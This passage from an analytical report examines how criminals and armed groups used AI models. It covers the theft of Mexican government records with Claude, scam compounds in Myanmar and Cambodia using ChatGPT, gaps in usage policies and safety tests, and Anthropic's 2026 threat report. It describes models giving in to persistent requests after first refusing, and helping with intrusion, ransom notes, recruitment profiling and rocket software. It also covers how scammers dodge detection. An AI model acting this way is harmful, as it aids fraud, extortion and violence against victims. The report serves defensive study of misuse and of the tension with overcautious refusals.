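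This case supports one part of the hypothesis about AI and armed groups, because the software did the work of a competent programmer for a criminal. Weak security still mattered. Expert Insights reports that the agencies could have prevented many of the flaws involved, and Trend Micro saw the same intruder fail against better-protected targets.

### The responses

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It also said it trains Claude on examples of such misuse, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains probes that can disrupt this kind of misuse.

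OpenAI also banned the intruder's accounts, but said its tools had refused to comply. This is hard to reconcile with Dragos' finding that GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. Perhaps OpenAI's models refused explicit requests for help with hacking but sorted and summarised the data. If so, the problem was missing context, since a request to summarise a server's files looks like office work unless there is some sign that the files are stolen.

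The Mexican authorities mostly denied the theft or said little. The electoral institute told Bloomberg that it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco said that only federal networks had been affected, thereby conceding that there had been a breach. The national digital agency didn't comment on the breaches. The tax authority didn't respond at first, but SC Media reports that it later dismissed the claim too.

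An agency that failed to notice a breach can deny it in good faith. There is also a precedent for doubting such denials. According to CloudSEK, another security company, the government of Oaxaca denied in 2024 that hackers had broken into its state police, and the hackers responded by putting their own image on the government's website. Denials also affect the people in the files, because an agency that says it lost nothing has no reason to warn them.

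### Whether Spanish mattered

Claude objected during a conversation in Spanish, so it had interpreted the user's request correctly and identified it as harmful. A language gap would mean that Claude readily complied in Spanish with requests it refused in English. Trend Micro found that Claude frequently refused when the user identified the target as a government body.

Spanish could still have weakened the refusals and let the intruder get through after fewer attempts. One person's conversations aren't enough to determine this. Measuring it would require sending the same requests many times in both languages, and neither Trend Micro nor Dragos did so.

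Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a roughly comparable earlier case, in which a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude helped break into the networks, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The ransoms demanded in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that some demands exceeded $500,000.

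Claude had therefore failed in much the same way before, without any Spanish. But that case doesn't give a clean comparison with English, because the criminal's standing instructions, as Anthropic reconstructs them, asked for replies in Russian. Later cases have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers intrusions by people who spoke Russian, French and Chinese, but a person's language is only a clue to the language of the prompts. The failures are clearly not peculiar to Spanish, but it remains unknown whether the Mexican agencies would have been better protected if the prompts had been in English.

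A coverage gap is also a poor explanation. Hacking is among the most prominent crimes in AI companies' threat models, and Anthropic puts cyber operations first in its 2026 list of harms. Safety training did lead the model to recognize the danger and refuse at first. Translating more training examples into Spanish might help a little, but the main problem is that the model complied when the user persisted.

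Account-level detection should have had a good chance of catching the intrusion. ThaiCERT puts the number of prompts to Claude above 1,000, and a monitoring system could have used Claude's objections as a warning. In August 2025, about four months before the Mexican intrusion began, Anthropic said it was developing a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) for this kind of data extortion. Either the classifier wasn't ready or it didn't recognise the activity in time, and Anthropic didn't say which in its public response.

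### What an extortionist could do with the records

In the 2025 case, the threat was to expose the stolen data. A hospital or a defence contractor will pay to keep its files private, and Claude tailored the extortion notes to the fines and embarrassment each victim would face. A Mexican shopkeeper's address isn't embarrassing, but an extortionist can use it to make a threat of violence believable.

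Live Science reports that the intruder extracted 15.5 million vehicle records, with number plates, names, taxpayer numbers and addresses. Someone who notes a car's plate could use them to find the owner's name and home address. A civil registry can supply the names of parents and children, and a tax file can help someone estimate how much the family could pay. Many telephone extortionists already claim to have investigated their victims, and records like these would let them actually do so.

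A language model makes such files easier to use, because searching a database by hand for promising victims is slow and records from different agencies are usually hard to combine. In the 2025 case, Claude organised thousands of personal records and drew up "profit plans" for each organisation, including options to extort the individuals whose data the criminal had taken. One plan, as Anthropic reconstructs it, was to threaten an organisation's major donors one by one, with a range of demands for each. This is direct evidence that a criminal has used a commercial model to turn stolen records into a list of people to extort, although the victims in that case were not facing gunmen.

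The files would add little to what a group already knows about a town where it collects protection payments. Tax data would also mislead the group about many small businesses, because more than half of Mexico's workers are in informal jobs and cash income often goes undeclared. The records would be more useful against people outside the group's territory, or people who had moved to escape it. A leaked address alone is dangerous for a woman hiding from a violent partner, because the partner could use it to find her without the help of AI.

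### A market that was already full

This theft was also far from the only source of such data. In late January 2026, hackers calling themselves Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes from Mexican institutions, about 15 times as much as was taken in this theft, affecting more than 36 million people, according to TV Azteca (2026). The two incidents are easy to confuse because they overlapped in time and both involved the tax authority. The digital agency said the Chronus leak happened because someone misused valid login details, which doesn't require AI.

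Older Mexican data has been offered for sale cheaply. CloudSEK reports that in 2024 a hacker group called Mexican Mafia asked $400 for 300,000 lines of an insurer's customer data, including telephone numbers and addresses, and $1,000, later $2,000, for personnel records from contractors' servers at the oil company Pemex. These are asking prices, and some of the institutions disputed the hackers' claims. Still, an armed group that wanted names and addresses could apparently have bought them for less than a shop might pay in a year of *cobro de piso*. Such data was already on sale before the AI-assisted theft, which may have added more and newer records.

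### No known buyer and no armed group

Gambit said in February that it didn't know whether or how the intruder had used the data. Its April report contains the nearest thing to evidence of use. Expert Insights describes a system that produced forged tax compliance certificates from live government data. Their digital signatures were invalid, but the certificates would have passed a visual check. Mexican companies need proof of tax compliance to win public contracts, so the forgeries suggest a plan for document fraud. They don't show that anyone used a certificate, and they are unrelated to extortion.

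The live look-up tool could have helped with the forgeries or supported a business selling searches to other criminals. No sale has come to light, and neither Trend Micro nor Dragos mentions a buyer or anyone who was threatened with these records.

No investigator has tied an armed group to the theft. Gambit didn't name a culprit but said it didn't suspect a foreign government. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. CloudSEK attributes a similar campaign against Latin American governments and companies, with medium confidence, to a hacking group called Mexican Mafia, but notes that nobody has attributed the Gambit case to that group. A prison gang in the United States also uses the name. The hackers sell data and deface websites, and nothing in CloudSEK's account suggests that they control territory.

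CyberCartel's name could cause the same confusion. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) describes it as a hacker group that used several AI models against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The evidence for a link to Mexico concerns hackers, not drug traffickers.

The intruder, or people using similar methods, may still be active. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced related attacks on Mexican ministries and water utilities. The attackers used servers that were still running in June 2026. If the same people were responsible, the account bans in February did little to hinder them.

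A link between the theft and extortion could take a long time to surface, because a victim who hears her own address on the telephone can't tell which database it came from. But if several victims reported that a caller had used a misspelled surname or out-of-date address found only in their tax files, investigators would have good reason to suspect this theft or the Chronus leak. The tax authority could also add invented taxpayers with working telephone numbers to its register, so that any threat to one of those numbers would show that somebody was using a stolen copy.

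## Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

There is detailed evidence of AI use in the theft of the Mexican records, but no sign that an armed group was involved. On Myanmar's border with Thailand, militias guard compounds where thousands of people run online fraud. OpenAI has found that a scam centre very likely located in Myanmar used ChatGPT, and it has banned several operations in Cambodia from its services. Its logs are direct evidence that these scam operations used a language model. It is less clear how much the model added to a business that was already taking in billions.

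### How a compound works

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. About three quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region. The largest cover more than 500 acres and have shops, restaurants and casinos behind walls topped with barbed wire. The office interviewed 19 survivors and reviewed the accounts of dozens more. That is enough evidence to describe how compounds operate but not to measure how common each abuse is.

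Most workers came because someone deceived them about the job or its conditions. Some know they will be committing fraud, but most of them don't expect to be locked in or beaten. After workers arrive, managers usually take their passports and often their phones. They may work 16 hours a day or more, sometimes through the night because the people they scam live in other time zones. All the survivors had suffered or seen violence amounting to torture, often as punishment for missing a target.

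Debt also keeps people inside. Managers set quotas, fine workers for small infractions and add any shortfall to what the worker owes. Because missed quotas increase the debt, managers have little reason to set quotas that workers can meet. One man from Bangladesh had to sign a contract to make $200,000 for the company in 18 months, and a survivor from Thailand had a target of $9,500 a day. Some survivors had to pay a "bill" of $3,000 or more before they could leave, and families have received ransom demands of up to $100,000.

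Running a scam compound involves a lot of paperwork, including records of shifts, beds, fines and loans for workers who often don't share a language with their supervisors. Much of what OpenAI found in the scammers' accounts was this kind of work.

### KK Park and the militia that guarded it

KK Park is a scam compound in Myawaddy, a township in Myanmar's Karen State. Kinetz (2025) writes in *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams* that it operated under the protection of the Karen National Army (KNA), like most compounds on the Thai border. The KNA is a militia affiliated with Myanmar's military, and was called the Karen Border Guard Force until 2024. A May 2025 press release from the U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*, accuses the KNA of leasing land to the crime groups that run the scams, selling them utilities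 and guarding their compounds. Survivors of KK Park reported seeing the militia's insignia on the guards' uniforms.

Britain had imposed sanctions on the militia's leader, Saw Chit Thu, in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. Khaosod English's *US Imposes Sanctions on Myanmar Ethnic Militia for ‘Facilitating Cyber Scams’* (2025) reports that the KNA denied the American accusations. The press release gives no evidence for its accusations, but the survivors' accounts make the claim about guards more convincing.

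In October 2025, Myanmar's military raided KK Park and began demolishing it. By 13 December the government said it had destroyed 413 buildings and would clear the remaining 222. Satellite images from 4 December had shown most buildings wholly or partly intact. Myanmar Witness' *Investigation into the destruction of KK Park II* confirmed 109 destroyed structures in one part of the site. Kinetz gives a breakdown from the same organisation of 31 flattened buildings and at least 78 partly damaged ones. These also add up to 109, so "destroyed" seems to include repairable buildings.

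The demolition may also have destroyed evidence. State television showed a steamroller crushing rows of computers, although a state newspaper said officials had properly collected all the evidence. A month later the Karen National Union, a rebel group that opposes the military, stormed another compound, Shunda Park. The group gave Thai investigators 604 mobile phones along with bank cards and computers. Devices like these could show which AI tools the workers used, including tools from companies that publish no reports about misuse.

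Many of KK Park's workers moved to other sites. The Thai military counted about 1,500 who left through official channels, out of a workforce of probably tens of thousands. One Filipina told the Associated Press that her company took dozens of staff and their computers to a nearby compound, where it resumed a gold-investment scam aimed at older American men.

Militias appear to profit when scam operations relocate. In September 2026, Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reported that the KNA was providing armed escorts for scammers leaving Shwe Kokko, its headquarters. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) cited residents who said that soldiers and militiamen at three checkpoints on another route collected at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) for each Chinese national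 who passed. The two militias on that route deny protecting the scammers.

On 27 November 2026, troops detained more than 150 people at three sites in a part of Myawaddy that the KNA controls. An eyewitness told Karen News that vehicles took the detainees to the KNA's liaison office (*Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy*, 2026). If these accounts are right, the militia can earn money both while a compound is open and when its tenants leave.

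### Landlords and officials in Cambodia

Cambodia's compounds need a landlord and officials who leave them alone, rather than a militia like the KNA. Survivors held in several countries told OHCHR that they had seen police officers take payments from compound managers, and that managers hid or moved workers before raids after being warned. *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Star, found that a powerful businessman's gambling empire had been the landlord of a compound in the border town of O'Smach.

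In August 2026 Cambodia's government announced that no scam compounds remained. It said it had raided 624 sites and deported more than 58,000 foreigners since July 2025, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). Yet AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reported that in June, Amnesty International had found that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86 sites it had identified.

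The two counts are hard to compare because Cambodia hasn't published a full list of the raided sites, as CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) points out. Some scam operations occupy a single flat, so 624 raids could have missed many large compounds. Better evidence that some compounds have closed comes from the anti-trafficking charity Blue Dragon, which told the Associated Press that it now receives far fewer calls from trafficked people, though the calls haven't stopped.

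Cambodia shows that fraud on this scale doesn't require an armed group. A well-connected landlord can provide guards and land that the police won't enter, much as a militia can.

### What the scammers asked ChatGPT to do

In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to a scam centre in Myanmar. The users had ChatGPT generate content for scams, and also used it to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some asked what penalties people face if the police catch them running online scams. OpenAI doesn't name the compound or say who guarded it, so the case can't be tied to KK Park or the Karen National Army (KNA).

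OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, Klub Romantis, which very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency followed the three stages that OpenAI finds in most scams: the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money).

For the ping, or first contact, the operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements and paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

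The zing took place on Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the flirtation. They invited the men to dating platforms that showed a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.

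For the sting, the operators invented a larger final fee, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. That is about $1,200, although OpenAI converts it to $12,000. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, they blocked him.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each target with his estimated "kill" value, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In isolated cases, users told the model that they were scam workers. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

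OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that ran a wider mix of schemes. The network was very likely in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet on the Thai border. Its members ran fake dating profiles, posed as investment experts and gambling platforms, and impersonated police officers who demanded fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

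Some users also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. EL PACCTO 2.0's study of recruitment had already reported that scam compounds use AI-written job offers, and these accounts are direct evidence of it. Others kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about visa overstays. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. These details closely match what survivors told OHCHR, though OpenAI says it can't determine any individual's circumstances.

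### Whether AI changed the business

Loss figures support OpenAI's finding that scammers mostly fitted AI into existing schemes. According to the US Treasury, Americans lost over $2 billion in 2022 to scams run from Southeast Asia, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Losses rose to $3.5 billion in 2023, but that increase can't be attributed to AI without knowing how much the workforce and the number of compounds grew.

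The Klub Romantis case also suggests that other factors mattered more than generated text. OpenAI believes targeted advertising was a key reason the men responded.

These operations probably gained most from translation. A Chinese-speaking supervisor could direct Indonesian workers without an interpreter, and a worker with poor English could pose as a lawyer or a lover when writing to an American. In another scheme from Cambodia, the operators used ChatGPT to translate a whole group conversation from Chinese in one block. The conversation was between an "investment expert" and several fake investors, and the operators staged it on WhatsApp for a single target, to whom it would have looked like a busy group of successful traders.

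But compounds still look for people who speak the victims' languages. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes UNODC's finding that job advertisements linked to the industry sought speakers of German, Polish, Spanish and other European languages. Some of these advertisements may be old, and operators may want people for voice or video calls. Still, operators would have little reason to recruit these speakers if AI translation had made them unnecessary.

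A language model could reduce the demand for trafficked labour by letting each worker handle more victims, but it could equally lead managers to raise workers' quotas. There is no good evidence yet for either effect. At Klub Romantis, a chatbot took over some of the early conversation, but people still worked in the reception and supervisor teams.

### People who use ChatGPT to spot scams

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The company says such checks happen millions of times a month, and that the model correctly recognised every scam in the October 2025 report when people asked about it. A free second opinion could help someone too embarrassed to ask a relative.

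However, the ratio doesn't measure whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. Someone may check a text message they would have ignored anyway, while an advertisement generated by a single scammer may reach thousands of people. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it counts either kind of use, and it can count only the scam activity it detects or estimates.

The figures also imply a lot of misuse. If people make at least two million checks a month, and this is at most three times the number of scam uses, then scammers use ChatGPT at least 650,000 times a month, assuming OpenAI counts both in the same way. That would be far too many uses for investigators to review by hand.

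### What OpenAI's records can't show

OpenAI describes Klub Romantis as likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but says that its main evidence is what the scammers typed or pasted into its products and that it couldn't verify their claims about income. Those claims may be inflated. A worker who risks a beating for missing a target has a strong reason to exaggerate in the daily report, and so does a team leader who reports to the owner.

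Independent evidence can sometimes show that a scam reached real people. OpenAI also banned accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money people had already lost to scammers. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts about that scheme. For the Poipet network, OpenAI has only conversations that mention hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars.

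Bank records or victims' complaints could establish how much money the scammers took, but not whether the same victims would have paid without AI. Answering that would require comparing similar scam teams with and without a language model, and only the operators have the data to do so.

OpenAI's cases are also not a representative sample of scam centres. They include only groups that it caught using its products, and careless groups are easier to catch. OpenAI publishes summaries rather than logs, so outsiders can't check how it located a network or how often its models refused to help.

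### Why refusing requests would stop little

Safety training could block some of what these groups asked for. Requests for an image of a passport in an invented name, or for a table that gives each romantic partner a "kill" value, are suspicious on their own. Refusing them would do little harm to honest users. But a scammer can make a fake passport with ordinary image-editing software and can label the table's column "expected revenue" instead.

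OpenAI found that in its October 2025 cases, most of scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks such as translation. A message saying "I miss you, did you sleep well?" reads the same whether it comes from an engineer working abroad or a man in Poipet pretending to be a woman in Singapore. A request to assign desks and beds to workers could also come from a hotel or a fruit-packing plant. These are context gaps, because identifying the misuse would require knowing who will receive the message, or whether the people in the dormitory can leave.

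Stricter refusals, such as declining to discuss scam compounds at all, could also hurt the people held inside them. A trafficked worker might use a chatbot to translate a plea for help or to ask whether the police will treat him as a criminal. The questions about criminal penalties that OpenAI saw from the Myanmar centre could have come from a manager worried about arrest or a captive worker hoping to go home.

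Records of debts and fines are harder to classify. Employers in many countries deduct loans and penalties from wages, so a model may not detect anything unusual in one payslip. A file that combines fines, growing debts, visa overstays and escape attempts is strong evidence of forced labour. But a user may never put all of this into one conversation, which is a reason to review the whole account and any connected accounts.

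### How account-level detection works

Account-level detection might start when one account is used to translate affectionate messages to 40 different men, all signed by the same woman, and then to request a fake trading screen. Automated systems can flag this combination of requests for a human investigator. The investigator can then look for other accounts that share a payment method, device, internet connection or pasted script, and ban the whole network at once so that its users have less time to adapt. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact signals it uses, presumably because scammers could use them to avoid detection.

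Honest businesses can produce similar patterns. A translation agency handles love letters for many clients, and a legal call centre keeps shift lists and sales targets. An investigator therefore needs evidence of deception, such as one employee playing several invented people or a customer paying a fee to claim a prize that doesn't exist. Looking for this evidence means reading private conversations, so a company that flags accounts too readily will invade the privacy of many innocent users.

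Information from another company can narrow the search. The Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. WhatsApp can see that an account contacts many strangers or that recipients report it, but it can read encrypted messages only if someone reports them. OpenAI can see a user drafting those messages but usually doesn't know whether anyone received them. A phone number or a phrase from a reported message can link the WhatsApp account to the OpenAI user. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each shared information that helped with further investigation.

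OpenAI also shared information about the Poipet network with "relevant authorities", which it did not name. Survivors described police officers who took money from the managers, so if a conversation reveals an escape attempt, passing it to the wrong police station could put the worker in danger. A ban carries a smaller risk to the worker, who still has to meet the quota after suddenly losing the translation tool.

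### After a ban

Bans come late and don't last. By the time OpenAI closed the Poipet accounts, the network may already have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI says large scam centres often try to start again with some changes after a disruption. Some groups in Cambodia told ChatGPT to remove em dashes, which many readers associate with AI, from its output.

Scam centres can also switch to another model. OpenAI's February report notes that people who misuse AI sometimes use different models at different points in their work. Its example is a Chinese influence campaign that also ran models on its own computers, not a scam centre, but doing this is no harder for fraud. Open-weight models, which account-level detection can't reach, now translate well and can easily draft a dormitory list. Replacing an automated receptionist takes more work, because someone has to connect the new model to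 the chat service and test it, but a coding model can help with that.

Scammers can switch language models without their victims noticing, but they can't so easily leave the messaging services and social networks where the victims are. The leads OpenAI shares with WhatsApp may therefore do more good than OpenAI's own bans. After WhatsApp closed one operation's fake investment groups, the operators generated messages that blamed the closure on false reports by a competitor. The closure had apparently interrupted conversations with people who had not yet paid, or who the scammers hoped would pay again.

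## Which crimes AI companies' policies and safety tests name

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban fraud and scams, so its investigators had a clear rule to apply to the scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia. It is harder to tell whether AI companies have thought about protection payments or the recruitment of gunmen. The companies keep most of their training data private, but they publish their usage policies, and other organisations publish test sets. Comparing these policies and test sets with the crimes in the earlier cases is a rough way to look for crimes they don't cover.

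### From a list of harms to a refusal

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. It also affects the model's answers, because developers often use the same categories in training and testing.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the risks Meta wanted to reduce when it trained Llama 2 on human feedback closely matched the model's use policy. Meta gave terrorism, theft and human trafficking as examples of criminal activity. A contractor writing training requests from that list will probably think of bombs and stolen cars. Someone from Michoacán might also think of the lookouts armed groups pay to watch the roads and report army patrols.

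Companies also run classifiers alongside the model to block banned requests and answers. These learn from labelled examples too. If all the examples of extortion are ransom notes and blackmail emails, the classifier may score a gang's payment table too low to block it.

A safety test usually measures the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. Suppose five of a test's 1,000 requests concern protection payments. A model that helps with all five and refuses the rest scores 99.5%. If the test left out those five requests, the model would score 100%, and the score would not show that it helps with protection payments.

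Anthropic writes in *Voluntary commitments* that its tests include misuse scenarios for risks covered by its usage policy, such as fraud and inciting violence, so a crime missing from the policy could also be missing from the tests. But Stanford CRFM points out that developers' rules for model behaviour go well beyond their public use policies. Private training data may therefore include crimes that the public policy omits.

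### Five crimes in six documents

The comparison covers five crimes: collecting protection payments, recruiting lookouts or gunmen, harassing loan-app borrowers, organising drug shipments and hiring teenagers for violence.

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) in December 2024. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* begins with the same prohibitions. For Meta, the comparison covers only Llama, because models in its newer Model API have a separate policy.

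The two test sets are AILuminate and HarmBench. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has about 24,000 requests in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps many of the requests secret so that developers can't train on them. HarmBench, which academic and non-profit researchers published in 2024, has 510 requests in seven subject categories.

In the table, "named" means the document uses a term for the crime itself, and "broader" means a wider category includes it. The entries for the test sets describe their categories, not their individual requests.

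| | Protection payments | Recruiting lookouts or gunmen | Loan-app harassment | Trafficking logistics | Hiring teenagers for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broader: threats, intimidation | Broader: violence | Broader: harassment | Broader: illicit activities | Broader: endangering minors |
| Anthropic | Broader: extortion | Broader: violence | Named: abusive debt collection | Named: illegal drug distribution | Broader: exploiting minors |
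| Google | Broader: intimidation | Broader: violence | Broader: harassment | Broader: illegal activities | Broader: violence |
| Meta (Llama) | Broader: threatening people | Broader: violence | Broader: harassment | Broader: illegal drugs | Broader: harm to children |
| AILuminate | Broader: non-violent crimes | Broader: violent crimes | Broader: non-violent crimes | Broader: non-violent crimes | Broader: violent crimes |
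| HarmBench | Broader: illegal activities | Broader: illegal activities | Broader: harassment | Broader: illegal activities | Broader: illegal activities |

Only two of the 30 entries are "named", and none is "absent". No crime could be absent from the four policies, because each policy has a catch-all. Meta, for example, bans "any other criminal activity", and Anthropic bans any violation of applicable law, so the companies can close an account over any of the five crimes. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that it takes action, including revoking access, when it detects someone trying to plan violence. But people who write training examples can't tell from a catch-all that they should include, for example, a lookout's shift schedule.

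The more detailed clauses suggest which offenders the companies had in mind. Anthropic lists extortion between scams and phishing in a section on fraud, which suggests an online criminal more than someone who collects protection money from shops in person. The only form of extortion OpenAI mentions is the sextortion of minors, meaning blackmail with sexual images. Its rules on young people cover grooming, unhealthy dieting and dangerous challenges. They don't mention recruitment by a gang, although a general ban on endangering anyone under 18 would cover it. These examples fit the worries of parents in wealthy countries better than those of parents in a cartel stronghold such as Culiacán, Mexico. None of the four policies mentions organised crime.

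HarmBench's individual requests are public, so readers can check them as well as its categories. One is for a strategy to make a company executive pay by threatening to release deepfake pornography, and another is for instructions on hiring a hitman. These are close to extortion and hired violence, but a model could refuse both and still organize a gang's payment records. HarmBench also draws on AI companies' published policies, so it may share some of their omissions.

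AILuminate's category for non-violent crimes covers fraud, theft, drugs and much else, so a good grade in it doesn't show how a model handles protection payments. Extortion is also hard to classify as violent or non-violent, because a polite invoice may depend on an earlier threat to burn down the shop.

These documents therefore establish that the companies prohibit the crime, which rules out the simplest version of the coverage gap, but they do not show whether the models have learned to recognise the crime.

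### What Anthropic investigated in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows which violations the company's investigators have pursued. It describes operations they disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and covers seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological threats, conventional weapons and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). The report has no separate category for organised crime.

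Anthropic could still act against a cartel, because the areas describe what people did with Claude, not what kind of group they belonged to. A script for an extortion call, for example, could fall under scams. The cyber cases also include extortion. Suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters stole companies' data and demanded money not to leak it. Another criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or by selling the data. This kind of extortion depends on finding a victim with valuable data, which a neighbourhood gang doesn't need if it can frighten a shopkeeper.

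The chapters on cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance and weapons include no Latin American criminal group. Latin America appears mainly as an audience for propaganda. A French advertising company's network of about 70 fake news sites targeted Brazil among other countries, and a contractor used Claude to write articles in Spanish for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The absence of cartels from Anthropic's cases is weak evidence that they don't use AI. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and a recruiter's job advertisement is neither notable nor novel. Criminals in the region may also use other companies' models, or use Claude without being noticed.

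In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded and funded. The user also had Claude write employment contracts, a scoring system for staff articles and a dismissal procedure, similar to the office work in the scam compounds. Claude refused the user's request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

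In the most serious case, a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, with separate copies of the model for coding, research and review. The Houthis, an armed movement, control much of northern Yemen, but Anthropic doesn't say whom the engineers worked for. The group was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to find out why. This fits the idea that AI helps most when it supplies a missing skill, since Claude did the work of software engineers. But the group already had hardware expertise, and there is no evidence that it has put a working weapon into service.

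In another case, a user who wrote in Chinese tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. The user was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, though Anthropic has low confidence in that attribution. Claude profiled people for signs of financial stress, family separation and disillusionment, and wrote messages in Syrian Arabic to potential recruits. It also translated their replies as they arrived, because the user knew no Arabic.

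This case is direct evidence that someone used a language model to select vulnerable people and hold recruitment conversations with them. Researchers haven't found such evidence for Mexican cartels. The recruiter apparently worked for a state, though, and wanted information rather than fighters. The case makes automated cartel recruitment more plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

The report also shows how a new type of misuse can lead to new safeguards. Anthropic first identified conventional weapons development as a category of misuse after its previous report, in November 2025. The company has since launched classifiers to detect and block more work on weapons and powerful explosives. Extortion by armed groups could also lead to new safeguards, but investigators would first have to find a case and recognise it.

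Local knowledge could help with that. The investigation in Bangui began with a tip from a project that researches Wagner. A Mexican or Colombian organisation that knows how recruiters write could tell AI companies what to look for, even without access to the companies' logs.

### What terrorist designations change

In February 2025 the United States designated the CJNG, the Sinaloa Cartel and six other Latin American groups as terrorist organisations. It added the Primeiro Comando da Capital and Comando Vermelho in June 2026. US law makes it a crime to knowingly give a designated foreign terrorist organisation "material support", which includes money, training, expert advice and people to work for it.

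All four companies ban the use of their models for terrorism, and Anthropic also bans material support for organisations associated with it. A request to find lookouts for the CJNG can now fall under these rules, whereas a company might previously have treated it as ordinary crime. That could matter because terrorism is a familiar category in safety training and tests. Companies could also have a stronger legal reason to investigate, since they might be providing a service to the group.

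However, none of the four policies defines terrorism or refers to the US list, so it is unclear how much the designations have affected training. A model may also have been trained on texts from before June 2026, most of which described the Primeiro Comando da Capital as a prison gang. The developer would have to update the training examples or a classifier to change how the model handles requests about the group.

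The designations matter less if the user doesn't name the group. A recruiter advertising for ranch guards has good reason to leave the name out. An extortionist might mention the CJNG to frighten a victim, but a model should refuse to help with a death threat regardless of who sends it. A rule that depends on the group's name would therefore block some careless criminals, but it would also block many reporters who name the group in their work.

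Terrorist designation is also a political decision, so similar crimes can be classified differently depending on who commits them. A demand for protection money may count as terrorism if it comes from the CJNG, but not if it comes from an undesignated gang or an impostor. The US has sanctioned the militia that guarded KK Park as a transnational criminal organisation, not a terrorist one.

Sanctions can affect a group's access to AI models even if no government has labelled it terrorist. According to ConductAtlas, Meta's Model API terms require customers to confirm that neither they nor their users are under sanctions that would prohibit access. The United States had already sanctioned the CJNG as a drug-trafficking organisation in 2015. This requirement gives Meta a reason to close a sanctioned group's account, but Meta must first work out who is behind the account.

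The designations complicate matters for extortion victims, because a shopkeeper who pays the CJNG is also giving money to a designated terrorist organisation. In 2007 the American banana company Chiquita pleaded guilty over payments to the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary force on the US list, and agreed to a $25 million fine. It said it had paid to protect its employees. US prosecutors are very unlikely to pursue a small shop in Michoacán, but a model trained to avoid anything that resembles financing terrorism might refuse to discuss the extortion demand, including how to gain time or where to get help.

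### Would naming more crimes help?

The argument for broad categories is that language models learn about crime from far more text than their safety examples. A model can recognize "pay every Friday or your shop will burn" as extortion without a rule about *cobro de piso*. If it has been trained to refuse to help with threats in general, it will probably refuse to help with this one. Broad categories also last longer, because gangs can change their slang faster than developers can retrain a model.

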